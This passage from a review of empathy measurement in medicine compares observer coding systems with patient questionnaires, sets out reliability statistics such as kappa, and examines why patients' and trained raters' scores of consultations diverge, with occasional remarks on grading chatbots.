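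In 100 recorded visits to general internists in Chicago and Vermont, Bylund and Makoul found 249 opportunities for empathy. The doctors acknowledged 66% of them and confirmed 14%. They shared a feeling or experience, which is level 5, only four times. The rarity of level 5 makes it easier to grade chatbots on this scale, because a chatbot that claimed a personal experience, such as waiting for a husband's biopsy result, would be making it up.

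### One conversation coded both ways

In this invented excerpt from the woman's follow-up visit, the doctor has just told her that the spot hasn't grown but that she needs another scan in a year.

| What she says | How the doctor answers | VR-CoDES | Empathic Communication Coding System |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Since the first scan I've barely slept, and I'm no use at work." | "I can give you something to help you sleep." | Cue (lost sleep). Explicit, closes room with advice | Challenge. Level 3 |
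| "I'm frightened it's what my father had." | "After what happened to him, anyone would be frightened." | Concern. Explicit, makes room for the feeling | Emotion. Level 4 |
| "And there's my boy. He's only nine." | "Let's get that next scan booked." | Cue (stressful circumstance). Not explicit, closes room by ignoring it | No opportunity, so no grade |
| "I did stop smoking, six weeks ago." | "That's hard to do. Well done." | No unpleasant emotion, so no code | Progress. Level 4 |

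The doctor's average level of 3.67 looks good against Bylund and Makoul's sample, where visits to female doctors averaged 3.27 and visits to male doctors 2.90. Under VR-CoDES, the doctor gave the patient room to say more after only one of three cues and concerns, a much lower share than Zhou's students did. Four remarks are too few to judge a doctor, but the gap between the two results comes from the systems' rules, not from careless coding. The offer of a sleeping pill addresses the patient's problem, but it also ends the conversation about why she can't sleep.

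The remark about her son matters most, because her worst fear is about who would look after him. A coder using Bylund and Makoul's system doesn't code it, because she hasn't stated an emotion, progress or a challenge. A coder using VR-CoDES marks it as a hint, which the doctor ignored, but gives it the same weight as the lost sleep. If the doctor had asked "What worries you about him?", the VR-CoDES coder would have recorded that the doctor explicitly invited her to say more, but Hepner's count of verbal empathy would not have changed.

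### Coding written messages

Researchers have already used both systems on text. Grimsbø, Ruland and Finset (2012), in *Cancer patients' expressions of emotional cues and concerns and oncology nurses' responses*, applied VR-CoDES to 283 electronic messages from cancer patients and 286 replies from nurses. They found 102 cues and 33 concerns, and the nurses responded to 85% of them. Written messages lack sighs, silences and murmurs, but the definitions based on wording still apply.

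Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, adapted Bylund and Makoul's system to messages between patients and family practices in Pennsylvania, partly to prepare for AI models that would do the coding. They removed the perfunctory level, which depends on body language, and added rules for signals specific to writing, so that capital letters, exclamation marks and "ugh" could count as anger or frustration. They also wanted to code how intense each opportunity was, but couldn't judge it from the text.

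Shetty and colleagues report that 13% of the 483 replies to messages with an empathic opportunity expressed empathy. That figure counts only levels 4 and 5. Another 68% were acknowledgements, such as asking a patient with a painful cyst whether it looked less inflamed. Bylund and Makoul class acknowledgement as explicit recognition of the patient's perspective, and if that counted as empathy, the figure would be 81%. The counts for each level are public, so readers can recalculate the figure with a different cut-off, but someone who sees only the 13% wouldn't know how heavily it depends on that choice.

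### Judging a whole consultation

Raters mark the conversation as a whole, whereas coders count utterances. One rating instrument, the Global Consultation Rating Scale (GCRS), derives from the Calgary-Cambridge guide, a framework that medical schools use to teach consultation skills. Raters score each of 12 areas as 0 for not done or poor, 1 for adequate or 2 for good, according to *Discussions about physical activity in general practice*, a study of recorded GP consultations. Some areas, such as the patient's perspective and developing rapport, are close to empathy, but others, such as providing structure and closing the session, are not. The objection that the CARE measure is too broad should therefore apply even more to the GCRS.

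Despite its name, the Four Habits Coding Scheme also relies on observer rating. Raters score 23 behaviours from 1 to 5 under four headings: investing in the beginning of the visit, eliciting the patient's perspective, demonstrating empathy, and investing in the end. Because empathy has its own heading, researchers can compare doctors on it without mixing in how well they closed the visit.

Psychotherapy researchers have narrower instruments. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling in which the counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code includes a single rating of the counsellor's empathy, which Xiao and colleagues describe as an "all at once" impression of the session. On the seven-point version they used, the lowest score means the counsellor showed no interest in the client's perspective, and the highest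 means the counsellor showed a deep understanding of it.

The Therapist Empathy Scale has nine items, including warmth and attunement to the client's inner world. In *Formality in psychotherapy* (2022), Lee, Chui and colleagues had trained observers use it to rate four sessions from each of 39 therapist-client pairs. The researchers wanted to know how a therapist's way of speaking relates to "clients' experience of therapist empathy", but the scores came from the observers, whose ratings may differ from what the clients experienced.

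Counting empathic statements and rating a whole conversation can give different results. If one doctor says "I understand how hard this is" five times, and another listens quietly and then says one thing that identifies exactly what the patient fears, the count favours the first doctor. A rater can favour the second, but only by relying on a personal sense of what matters, which is why Bylund and Makoul distrust overall ratings.

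In Hepner and colleagues' study of 56 students, an experienced communication teacher's overall rating of empathy correlated at 0.56 with the count of verbal empathy and at 0.68 with a score for non-verbal behaviour. The overall rating evidently reflected much that the verbal count did not. However, the same teacher also helped code the verbal and non-verbal behaviour, which may have made the scores agree more closely than they would have with independent observers.

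### How far observers agree

Two coders can agree often merely because one category is very common. Suppose each of them decides that 90 out of 100 replies make room. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 88 of 100 replies and would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Their agreement is only a third of the way from chance to perfect, even though 88% sounds excellent.

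Bylund and Makoul's two coders reached a kappa of 0.73 for the doctors' responses. Because two thirds of the responses were at one level, the coders would have agreed on roughly half of them by chance, so a kappa of 0.73 means they agreed on about 86%. Shetty and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.77 for finding the opportunities in messages and 0.91 for grading the replies.

Coders using VR-CoDES agree about as well. In *Development of the Verona coding definitions of emotional sequences*, Del Piccolo, de Haes and colleagues (2011) report agreement of 0.90 for the clinician's responses in 20 psychiatric interviews. Zhou's coders began at 0.78 and reached 0.83 after discussing their disagreements in detail. These values are high, but they come from small teams that trained together. A new team with the same manual might well do worse at first.

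For ratings on a scale, researchers usually estimate reliability from variances, as they do for patients' questionnaires. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, had four doctors who teach communication skills rate 56 recorded consultations on the GCRS, converted to a score from 0 to 10. The variance between consultations was 1.01. The variance between raters of the same consultation was 1.18, so the raters differed over a given consultation slightly more than the consultations differed from one another. The reliability of an average over n raters is

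reliability = variance between consultations / (variance between consultations + variance between raters / n)

With one rater, that gives 1.01 / (1.01 + 1.18), or 0.46, and with four, 1.01 / (1.01 + 0.295), or 0.77. A fifth rater would raise it to 0.81. So a single expert's mark is a poor guide to how good a consultation was, while the average of four or five is a decent one.

Reliability may be lower than 0.77 in everyday use. The same four people rated every consultation, and the calculation removes consistent differences in their strictness. If different raters marked different consultations, a strict rater would lower the scores of only the consultations they rated. Burt and colleagues also chose half of the consultations for their low patient scores, which may have raised the figure by making the sample more varied than usual.

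Five raters give a reliable score for one consultation, but they would have to watch several to learn how good the doctor is in general. Five is therefore not comparable with the 38 to 57 patients that most of the studies of doctors needed for a reliable score of a doctor overall.

The GCRS scores were also well below the maximum, with a median of 4.3 and a high of 6.8. Unlike the Scottish nurses' CARE scores, they had no ceiling effect, which occurs when so many scores are near the maximum that good and very good performances look the same.

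Ratings of empathy alone are no easier to agree on. Xiao and colleagues report a reliability of 0.60 for motivational-interviewing empathy scores. If that figure describes one rater, averaging two raters' scores would raise it to 0.75. When they reduced the scores to "high" and "low", kappa was 0.74, but the two groups averaged 5.90 and 2.16 out of 7. Raters who can distinguish such different sessions may still be unable to rank two fairly good ones, as most comparisons between competent clinicians or chatbots would require.

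More training doesn't necessarily solve this. In *ComOn-Coaching*, a trial of communication training for cancer doctors, two psychologists had eight training sessions of three to four hours each. Their reliability was 0.64 for rating how well the doctor structured the conversation and only 0.54 for rating how the doctor dealt with emotions.

Checklists seem to help raters agree a little more. Common Ground, a tool for assessing medical interviews, has both a checklist and an overall rating. According to *Measurement of person-centred consultation skills among healthcare practitioners*, a review of validation studies, two raters' checklist scores correlated at 0.92 and their overall ratings at 0.85. When the raters scored cases a second time, one rater's two sets of overall ratings correlated at 0.87 and the other's at only 0.63.

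### What observers miss and what they may over-reward

Burt and colleagues point out that an observer usually knows nothing about the patient's history with the doctor or the practice. A joke that sounds dismissive on the recording may be an old one between a doctor and patient who like each other. The observer judges whether the doctor followed good practice, while the patient reports how the doctor's behaviour affected her.

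Strict definitions can also exclude real emotion. Del Piccolo and colleagues describe a study that compared VR-CoDES with a close qualitative reading of the same kind of talk. The qualitative reading found expressions of emotion that the coders had considered too faint to count. VR-CoDES also stops at the clinician's reply, so a coder can credit the clinician for giving the patient a chance to say more even if the patient never noticed it. The patient's response is recorded only if she immediately gives another cue or concern.

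Coding by trained observers takes considerable time. Learning VR-CoDES takes one full day, according to *Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequence (VR-CoDES)*, a page from EACH, an international healthcare communication association. Using it takes much longer, and Zhou's team spread the coding of 40 videos over ten months. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate of 85 minutes to code 20 minutes of motivational interviewing, including training time. At that rate, 1,000 20-minute sessions would take one coder about 1,400 hours. The time per session doesn't fall much with volume, because coders leave and those who stay drift away from the definitions.

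Written criteria may also reward textbook technique. Burt's raters taught communication skills and used a scale derived from a teaching guide. A doctor who had learned the guide's phrases could score well without much interest in the patient. The problem is worse with chatbots, which can produce such phrases easily. Shetty and colleagues count "I'm sorry you have to deal with that" as confirmation, which is level 4 in Bylund and Makoul's system. A chatbot that opened every reply to bad news with that sentence would get level 4 each time, though a user might find the repetition grating. Someone rating the whole conversation could mark the chatbot down for repeating itself, but a coder who grades each reply separately would have no rule for doing so.

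## How closely patients and observers agree about the same consultation

If patients and trained observers ranked consultations for empathy in nearly the same order, either score could serve as the standard for chatbots, and assessors could use the cheaper one. Researchers can check this by filming consultations, asking each patient to rate empathy right afterwards, and having observers score the recordings.

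A correlation between patients' and observers' scores shows whether they rank consultations similarly, but not whether they rate empathy equally high. This is hard to judge unless patients and observers fill in the same form, because there is no known way to convert a score of 91 out of 100 on a patient questionnaire to an observer's scale from 0 to 10.

Many of the available studies compare a patient's empathy score with an observer's score for general communication, or use general communication scores for both. A low correlation may then mean that the patient and observer saw the consultation differently, or only that they answered different questions.

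### Fifty-six consultations with English GPs

Burt and colleagues compared general communication scores. They filmed 45 GPs at 13 English practices, and 529 of the 741 eligible patients agreed to take part. Straight after the consultation, each patient rated the doctor's communication that day on seven items, including listening, explaining, and treating the patient with care and concern. The researchers converted the answers, which ran from "very poor" to "very good", to a score from 0 to 100. Answering "good" to every item gave a score of 75.

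The team chose 56 recordings to show the four trained raters. They took the 28 consultations with the lowest patient scores and added 28 at random from those in which the patient had marked everything as good or very good. In the national survey that supplied the questions, 94% of patients answer "good" or "very good" to every question about how the GP communicated. A random sample of 56 would have contained only three or four patients with any complaint, too few to show whether observers noticed the same faults. For the same reason, the team recruited only practices in the lowest quarter of the national scores.

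Even in this sample, 21 of the 56 patients gave the maximum score of 100, and the median was 91. The correlation between the patient's score and the four raters' average score was 0.29, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). With so few consultations, the true correlation could be from about zero to a little over 0.5.

Measurement error partly explains why the correlation between patients' and raters' scores is only 0.29. The raters' average had a reliability of 0.77, and dividing 0.29 by the square root of 0.77 gives 0.33, the adjusted correlation that Burt and colleagues report. This doesn't correct for error in the patients' scores, which nobody can estimate when each consultation has only one patient. If those scores had a reliability of 0.7, similar to Mercer's unpublished figure for CARE scores a month apart, correcting for their error too would raise the correlation to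 about 0.4.

The sampling probably pushed the figure up. Choosing consultations with unusually low patient scores spreads the scores out, and a wider spread makes a given relationship show up as a higher correlation. The standard correction is

r in ordinary practice = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the spread of patient scores in ordinary practice divided by their spread in the sample. If ordinary scores had two thirds of the spread, a correlation of 0.29 would fall to about 0.20. Burt and colleagues mention a bias in the other direction, though. GPs who communicated badly may have refused to be filmed, which would have left the observers with less variation to pick up.

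The single coefficient also hides a lopsided pattern, which appears when the consultations are split into thirds by the observers' scores.

| Observers' score | Patient gave under 75 | Patient gave 75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 11 | 8 |
| Middle third | 4 | 15 |
| Highest third | 3 | 15 |

Patients nearly always thought a consultation was good when observers did, but their ratings varied widely when observers thought it was poor. Patients gave scores of 75 or more to 8 of the 19 consultations that observers rated worst.

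In ordinary practice, a much larger share of the consultations that observers rated poorly would have high patient scores, because few patients there give low ones. In the sample, the observers' lowest third included 61% of the consultations with low patient scores (11 of 18) and 21% of the others (8 of 38). Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 patients at an ordinary surgery would give a low score (under 75). If the sample's percentages held, observers would rate about 31 of those 50 consultations poorly, along with 200 of the other 950. About 87% of the consultations they rated poorly would then have a high patient score. This estimate is rough, partly because ten of the 38 patients who gave high scores in the sample had some complaint and so weren't typical of contented patients. Still, a low patient score is fairly good evidence that observers would find fault, while a high score is weak evidence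 that they wouldn't.

Burt and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of GP trainees. One found no association between patient and observer ratings, though with a sample of only 19, and the other found a weak to moderate association.

### Patients' empathy scores against general communication ratings

Brown, Chng and colleagues (2023), a group that includes the surgeon David Ring at the University of Texas at Austin, asked patients specifically about empathy. For *There is Little or No Association Between Independently Assessed Communication Strategies*, they filmed visits to 12 clinicians who treat bone, joint and muscle problems. For 112 of these visits, the patient filled in the Jefferson patient scale and two communication scholars rated the clinician on the Liverpool Communication Skills Assessment Scale. The paper reports little or no association between the scholars' ratings and the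 patients'. The scholars agreed with each other very well, with a reliability of 0.92 for the total score, so disagreement between them can't explain this result.

Brown and colleagues divided the patients' scores into higher and lower, and found that better-rated communication raised the odds of a high empathy score by a factor of 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.3, p = 0.02). The association is small, though perhaps not as small as the paper's title suggests. If the factor applies to each point on the 36-point scale, as is usual in such models, a visit that the scholars rated six points higher had about 1.8 times the odds of a high empathy score. However, the lower end of the interval is compatible with almost no relation.

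The analysis also accounted for which clinician each patient had seen, so it mostly tests whether patients felt more empathy in a clinician's better visits. Patients might still prefer the better communicators among the 12 clinicians, and a correlation across all the visits would have detected that preference.

The group then tried a different instrument, the Communication Quality Analysis, in case the Liverpool scale had been the wrong tool. In Ponce, Cordero and colleagues (2025), *Does Communication Effectiveness Assessed by Communication Scholars Correlate with Patient Perception*, three trained observers used it to rate 108 filmed visits. Their ratings had no detectable association with the empathy that patients perceived. Only how well patients accommodated their pain had a strong enough association to enter the final analysis, with a correlation of 0.17 (p = 0.08), so the correlation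 for communication was presumably weaker. But 108 visits can't rule out a true correlation of around 0.3, so this result is consistent with the 0.29 from the English GPs.

Ponce and colleagues conclude that the field still needs measures of the factors associated with poor patient experience that clinicians can change. Brown and colleagues had left open two explanations: good communication isn't enough for a good experience, or the existing measures are inadequate. The second deserves some weight here, because scores on the Jefferson patient scale were almost interchangeable with satisfaction ratings in the American validation study. A patient's satisfaction with a visit about a painful shoulder may depend on much besides how the clinician talked.

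### Picking out the observer's empathy score

The Four Habits Coding Scheme has a separate mark for empathy, so it can be used to check whether patients' ratings track observed empathy better than they track communication as a whole. In *Do HCAHPS Doctor Communication Scores Reflect the Communication Skills of the Attending*, Velez, Kaw and colleagues (2017) used the scheme at the Cleveland Clinic. A trained research nurse watched 28 hospital doctors with three newly admitted patients each. The researchers compared her marks with 1,003 responses to HCAHPS, the American national survey that asks hospital patients how often their doctors treated them with respect, listened, and explained things clearly.

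The total Four Habits score correlated only weakly with a doctor's survey score for communication (0.10), as did the empathy mark (0.20). However, the survey asks about all the doctors a patient saw, and the hospital attributes the answers to the doctor in charge at discharge. When Velez and colleagues kept only the 325 patients who had the same hospital doctor throughout, the empathy mark correlated at 0.44 with the communication score and at 0.52 with the question about respect. The correlation for the Four Habits total was 0.28 and not significant.

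There is only thin evidence that patients and observers agree fairly well when both judge the empathy of the same doctor. Velez and colleagues calculated 36 correlations and only these two were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at a 5% threshold. Both did appear where a real link was most likely, which counts in their favour. But the confidence interval for the correlation of 0.44 runs from 0.08 to 0.70, and the nurse's empathy marks averaged about 4.65 out of 5, so her marks also showed a ceiling effect.

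The study also compared scores for each doctor rather than for each consultation. The nurse watched each doctor with three patients, but the survey scores came from a year's worth of patients. Such a study can show whether a doctor whom observers consider empathic tends to please patients, but not whether a patient and an observer agree about the same conversation. The equivalent for chatbots would be to compare each chatbot's average user rating with coders' marks for a handful of other people's chats.

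Surchat and colleagues had the reverse mismatch, with observers assessing empathy and patients rating satisfaction, quality and trust. Across 244 consultations with Swiss GPs, neither overall ratings on the Therapist Empathy Scale nor a count of empathic statements significantly predicted whether patients gave the top score on any of these outcomes. The estimates for the count were all close to no effect. The estimate linking rated empathy to satisfaction was less precise. A rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with 1.76 times the odds of full satisfaction, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 3.57. Depending on the outcome, 47% to 84% of patients gave the top score, which left little variation to predict.

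Very few studies have used both a coding system and an empathy questionnaire in the same real consultations. One pilot, *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations*, used VR-CoDES and the CARE measure with patients who had Huntington's disease or prostate cancer. It covered only 22 recordings, so a correlation would have a margin of error of more than 0.4 either way.

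### Whether they notice the same improvement

Patients and observers might agree about whether training improved doctors' empathy even if they disagree about individual visits. In *Training residents in patient-centred communication and empathy*, Noordman, Post and colleagues (2019) gave nine Dutch hospital residents three days of training, and different patients rated them before and after. The average CARE score rose from 39.5 to 42.7 (p = 0.04), while an observer's empathy score, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 3.75 to 3.95 (p = 0.13).

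Both scores moved in the same direction, so this is not clear evidence that patients saw a change the observer missed. The observer's instrument was also too noisy to settle the question. When a second observer scored a tenth of the recordings, the average kappa was only 0.26. Kappa may understate the agreement somewhat because it can count a 4 and a 5 as full disagreement, and Noordman and colleagues say that the two observers' scores were often that close. They did not blind the observers to which recordings came after the training, which should have made an improvement easier to find.

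The observer recorded one clear change, a fall in the intrusiveness of the residents' computer use from 2.35 to 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 5. Patients gave significantly higher marks for "Really listening", the CARE item that mentions looking at the computer. Perhaps the patients and the observer noticed the same change, but the observer had to record it in a different category. Noordman and colleagues suggest testing whether patients judge empathy largely by computer use.

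### Simulated patients and observers with the same form

Hepner and colleagues came closest to having patients and observers rate empathy in the same way. In their practice examinations in Geneva, the simulated patient and the observer each gave the student an overall empathy mark out of 10 and filled in the five Jefferson statements. Their overall marks correlated at 0.44 and their Jefferson totals at 0.63. With 56 students, the margins of error are roughly 0.20 to 0.63 and 0.44 to 0.77, so agreement may not really be higher on the Jefferson statements. Higher agreement would make sense, because five specific statements give both raters more of the same things to look for than the single word "empathy" does.

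Scores depended less on which form was used than on who filled it in. The simulated patients' overall marks correlated at 0.88 with their own Jefferson totals, and the observer's overall marks correlated at 0.89 with the observer's own totals. Raters seem to develop one impression of the student and record it on whichever form they are given.

Neither the simulated patients' ratings nor the observer's closely matched the amount of verbal empathy coded with VR-CoDES. The count of verbal empathy correlated at 0.27 with the simulated patients' overall mark and at 0.56 with the observer's. The observer seems to have responded to empathic statements and the simulated patients mostly to something else, although the observer had also helped with the coding. On the Jefferson form, the difference nearly disappeared, with correlations of 0.34 for the simulated patients and 0.41 for the observer. The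 average student made fewer than two remarks that counted as verbal empathy, so one extra remark could change a student's rank considerably.

The simulated patients and the observer used the same forms, so their average scores can also be compared. The patients gave higher scores, averaging 7.4 out of 10 compared with the observer's 5.9, and 26.1 out of 35 on the Jefferson form compared with the observer's 23.1.

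Dufayet, Piot and colleagues found the same difference with the CARE measure in *CARECOS study* (2024). Examiners and simulated patients filled in the form at the same time for 129 medical students in Paris. Agreement was moderate overall and poor on some items, and the examiners gave lower scores. Some of the simulated patients were teachers and the others were members of the public. The gap was larger with the teachers, but it should have been smaller if professional training made observers strict. Playing the patient may itself make people more generous. However, each kind of simulated patient worked with only four groups of students, so strict examiners may have happened to fall in the teachers' groups.

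Patients don't always give higher scores than observers. In the study of shared decision-making, the simulated patients scored slightly lower than the faculty observers, so no fixed correction would turn a patient's score into an observer's. A fixed correction probably wouldn't work even within the English study, because patients and observers gave similar scores to good consultations but very different scores to many of the poor ones.

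### The studies side by side

| Study | Setting | Patients | Patient's tool | Observer's tool | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burt and colleagues | English general practice | Real | Seven communication questions | GCRS, four raters | 56 consultations | r = 0.29 |
| Brown and colleagues | Bone, joint and muscle care | Real | Jefferson patient scale | Liverpool scale, two raters | 112 visits | Odds ratio 1.1 |
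| Ponce and colleagues | Filmed clinic visits | Real | Perceived empathy | Communication Quality Analysis, three raters | 108 visits | No association found |
| Velez and colleagues | American hospital | Real, but not the same patients | HCAHPS communication questions | Four Habits, one nurse | 28 doctors | r = 0.10 for the total; 0.44 for empathy with one doctor throughout |
| Surchat and colleagues | Swiss general practice | Real | Satisfaction, quality and trust | Therapist Empathy Scale; count of statements | 244 consultations | No significant link |
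| Noordman and colleagues | Dutch hospital clinics | Real | CARE measure | Communication scale with an empathy item | 9 residents, 120 patients | Patients' scores rose significantly, observer's did not |
| Hepner and colleagues | Student examination, Geneva | Simulated | Overall mark; Jefferson patient scale | The same two forms, one rater | 56 students | 0.44 and 0.63 |
| Dufayet and colleagues | Student examination, Paris | Simulated | CARE measure | CARE measure | 129 students | Moderate agreement, examiners lower |

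Only the two student examinations used empathy questionnaires for both patients and observers, and they were also the only two with simulated patients. The higher correlations in Geneva could therefore come from the matching forms as much as from the simulated patients. When Hepner and colleagues compared different tools, the simulated patient's mark and the coded words, the correlation dropped to about 0.3, no higher than for the English GPs' patients. A study that gave real patients and observers the same empathy form for the same visits would separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did that.

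### Why simulated patients agree more with observers

Simulated patients differ from real ones in several ways that should bring their ratings closer to an observer's, so matching forms probably don't fully explain the agreement.

Simulated patients have no private worries. Those in Geneva all played women of about 30 with similar jobs, sources of stress and levels of worry, and they practised how many hints to drop and how to phrase them. A real patient can mark a doctor down for missing a worry that she never voiced, but the observer in Geneva had written the cases and so knew what worries there were to miss.

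Simulated patients also see many performances of the same scene. Five of them covered 56 students, about 11 each, so they could compare students much as an observer does. Fifty-six real patients would each have their own idea of what "very good" means, and that variation in strictness adds noise when researchers compare their scores with any other measure.

Finally, the simulated patients' scores varied more, which tends to raise a correlation. Fourth-year and sixth-year students differ more in skill than practising doctors who volunteer for research, and the simulated patients used most of the scale. Their Jefferson totals ranged from 9 to 35 with a standard deviation of 6.9, compared with about 4.6 among the patients of the 40 South Indian physicians. If the Geneva scores had varied that little, the correction for spread used above would reduce the correlation of 0.63 to about 0.48. The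 wider spread therefore explains a good part of the difference in agreement between simulated and real patients, but not all of it.

Real patients may also hold back criticism of a doctor they depend on, which a simulated patient has little reason to do.

These advantages make simulated patients useful for examinations but a poor guide to how closely real patients agree with observers. Chatbot studies in which volunteers play a patient from a script have the same problem, because a volunteer who knows only the worries in the script is closer to an observer than to someone who opens a chat about their own worries.

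### The range the evidence supports

For a single consultation with a real patient, the evidence is consistent with a correlation between zero and about 0.35, and 0.1 to 0.3 seems most likely. This estimate rests mainly on the English study and the two from Ring's group, which all used observer ratings of general communication rather than empathy. A correlation between two empathy measures could well be higher. The 0.44 from the Cleveland Clinic is slight evidence of this, but it compares doctors rather than single consultations and may be due to chance. When simulated patients and observers use the same form, 0.4 to 0.65 is a reasonable estimate, though nearly all the support comes from a single observer in Geneva.

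Even the higher range is below 0.70, the benchmark for two scales that measure the same construct. Measurement error doesn't fully explain the shortfall for real patients, because measures with the reliabilities used above for the English study (0.7 and 0.77) could still correlate at up to about 0.73.

Correlations of this size are easier to judge as the chance that patients' and observers' scores rank the same one of two randomly chosen consultations higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that someone who chose the better consultation by patients' scores would agree with the observers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At 0.63, the Geneva figure for the Jefferson form, they would agree about 72% of the time.

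## Why the ratings differ: reluctance to criticise, or two different things measured

In the English study, patients and trained raters disagreed mainly about consultations the raters judged poor, many of which patients scored favourably. These patients may have noticed the poor communication but not wanted to mark their doctor down, which would make their scores too high. Alternatively, the raters may have judged whether the doctor followed good practice while the patients reported how the conversation had affected them, in which case both scores could be accurate.

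Anyone choosing a standard for empathy needs to know which explanation is closer to the truth. If patients are reluctant to criticise, asking them differently could bring their scores closer to the raters'. If the two scores measure different things, improving the questionnaire won't make either a substitute for the other.

### What goes into a patient's answer

Before comparing the scores, Burt and colleagues drew up a model of what might influence a patient's answer. It includes the characteristics and past experiences of both patient and doctor, and the patient's longer relationships with that doctor and with the practice. The outcome of the visit can also affect the patient's answer, whereas an observer sees little beyond the consultation itself.

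Good communication has to take some of these influences into account. Burt and colleagues give the example of health literacy, which may make the same words from a doctor work well for one patient and badly for another. If the woman with the spot on her lung can't follow an explanation that a nurse would find clear, her low mark is accurate for her.

Other influences on patients' ratings are errors however empathy is defined. In *Doctors' engagements with patient experience surveys in primary and secondary care*, an interview study, a GP describes patients who have a bad experience at reception and carry it into the consulting room, so that it affects all their feedback. A rude receptionist can make the visit worse without changing how empathic the doctor is.

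### Patients watching their own consultations

The most direct evidence of reluctance comes from interviews in the same research programme, reported by Roland, Campbell and colleagues in *Improving Patient Experience in Primary Care*. Researchers showed 52 patients the recording of their own consultation, up to four weeks later, and asked them to explain the ratings they had given. The researchers had hoped to include dissatisfied patients, but none of the 52 had ticked "poor" or "very poor" for anything.

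Many were more critical in conversation than on the form. One man had marked his doctor "good" for listening, yet told the interviewer that she did most of the talking and hadn't given him enough time to explain his symptoms. Roland and colleagues found three main reasons for such mismatches:

- Patients felt loyal to the doctor or the practice. One mentioned that her GP had phoned when her mother died.
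- They compared the visit with what they had expected. One woman had feared that the doctor would dismiss her, so she was pleased to get medicine, though she didn't think the consultation was especially good.
- They felt less powerful than the doctor, depended on him, or worried about the consequences for him. One said that "you don't want to get anybody into trouble".

The researchers found the same reasons in 23 further interviews with Pakistani patients, who could choose which language to speak.

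Burt, Newbould and colleagues (2017) quantified the mismatch in *Investigating the meaning of ‘good’ or ‘very good’ patient evaluations of care*. They took 230 statements, each about one questionnaire item, from 50 of these interviews. Two GPs who didn't know the patients' ratings classified the statements.

| Patient's mark for the item | Positive statements | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
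| Very good | 84.6% | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Good | 41.9% | 39.2% | 18.9% |

One patient who had given a favourable mark for listening said in an interview, "No, he didn't listen to me." Because the patient contradicted their own questionnaire answer, the idea that patients and observers measure different things can't explain the discrepancy.

But such cases were fairly rare. All 22 negative statements came from seven of the 50 patients, so the 18.9% is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 43.3%). Burt and colleagues also suggest that patients may find it hard to judge care that is less than very good, which would fit the many neutral statements. If reluctance were the main reason for the disagreement with trained raters, more patients should have complained once they had the chance. The count of negative statements may be too low, though, because it covered only the first answer about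 each item, and some patients may have been polite to the interviewer too.

Watching the recording may also have prompted new criticism. A patient called Emma in the report had rated parts of her consultation "very good", but while watching she noticed that the doctor hadn't picked up on things such as her cough. Another told the interviewer, "I suppose you're proving to me that I marked that wrong". Neither patient seems to have been hiding a complaint. The recording let them judge the visit more as an observer would, and their original ratings may have accurately reported how it felt at the time.

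### The case that both are right

Colin, another of the patients, praised his GP for answering his question while carrying on with some work. He thought a doctor who stopped to give him full attention might forget what the doctor had been doing. A rater trained on a communication guide would probably have marked the GP down for this. Colin praised the doctor again with the recording in front of him, so he wasn't just being polite on a form. Both judgements could be right, because the doctor could have departed from good practice without harming Colin.

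Observer coding and patient questionnaires may differ as the dose of a painkiller differs from the relief it brings. Two people who take the same dose often get different amounts of relief, even when the dose is measured correctly and both report their pain accurately. If observers measure the empathy expressed and patients report its effect on them, patients' scores should vary even among consultations that observers rate the same.

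This view can also explain why the disagreement was mostly about poor consultations. Good practice consists largely of habits that work with nearly everyone, such as asking what the patient is worried about. Few patients leave unhappy when a doctor follows these habits, but the effect of neglecting them depends on the patient. Someone with a simple ear infection and no particular worries may lose nothing, while the woman with the spot on her lung may go home without having mentioned her worst fear. Raters would give both consultations a low score, but only the woman would do the same, even if both patients answered candidly.

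When they planned the study, Burt and colleagues expected that patients and raters might be assessing "related but distinct constructs", and they used the raters to represent professional norms, not as better judges than patients. To explain why patients scored poor consultations so highly, however, they consider only a ceiling effect and reluctance to criticise, and they find reluctance more plausible. They cite earlier research in which users of mental health services made allowances for poor care and surgical patients who depended on their carers reinterpreted bad experiences favourably. That research is good evidence that reluctance exists, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement between patients and trained raters comes from it.

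The argument that patients and observers are both right relies on a weak assumption, that patients report the effect of that particular conversation. A patient who gives a high mark partly because her GP once phoned about her mother's death is describing a relationship. Patients are also asked how good the doctor was at listening or explaining, which means judging the doctor's performance, much as an observer does. A patient who instead reports how the visit felt is answering a slightly different question from the one on the form.

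### What laypeople and professionals mean by empathy

Patients and observers could also disagree because they have different ideas of empathy. In the web experiment in *Ethnicity and clinical empathy in primary care consultations*, members of the public watched a standard or enhanced version of an acted consultation, and 209 commented on what they liked or disliked. Viewers made 96 positive and 20 negative comments about the enhanced consultations, and 59 positive and 100 negative comments about the standard ones. The comments were about interest in the patient, respect, warmth and hope, and clear explanation of decisions and treatment options. Black British, White, East Asian and South Asian viewers raised similar points.

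Interest, respect and warmth would fit most professional accounts of empathy. The CARE form also includes clear explanation, but the definition behind the Jefferson patient scale does not. Laypeople therefore seem to value much the same things as professionals, but also to judge doctors on things the narrower definitions leave out. However, the viewers were describing what they liked about a consultation, which may differ from what they would call empathy.

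Non-verbal behaviour could cause disagreement when observers code only words. In the Geneva examinations, an experienced teacher's overall empathy rating followed the students' non-verbal behaviour more closely than their empathic statements. Burt and colleagues cite a study in which observers' ratings of aspects of both verbal and non-verbal behaviour predicted patients' satisfaction with communication. However, the omission of non-verbal behaviour can't explain much of the disagreement in the English study, because those raters watched video and could consider tone and posture.

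### Scores that bunch at the top

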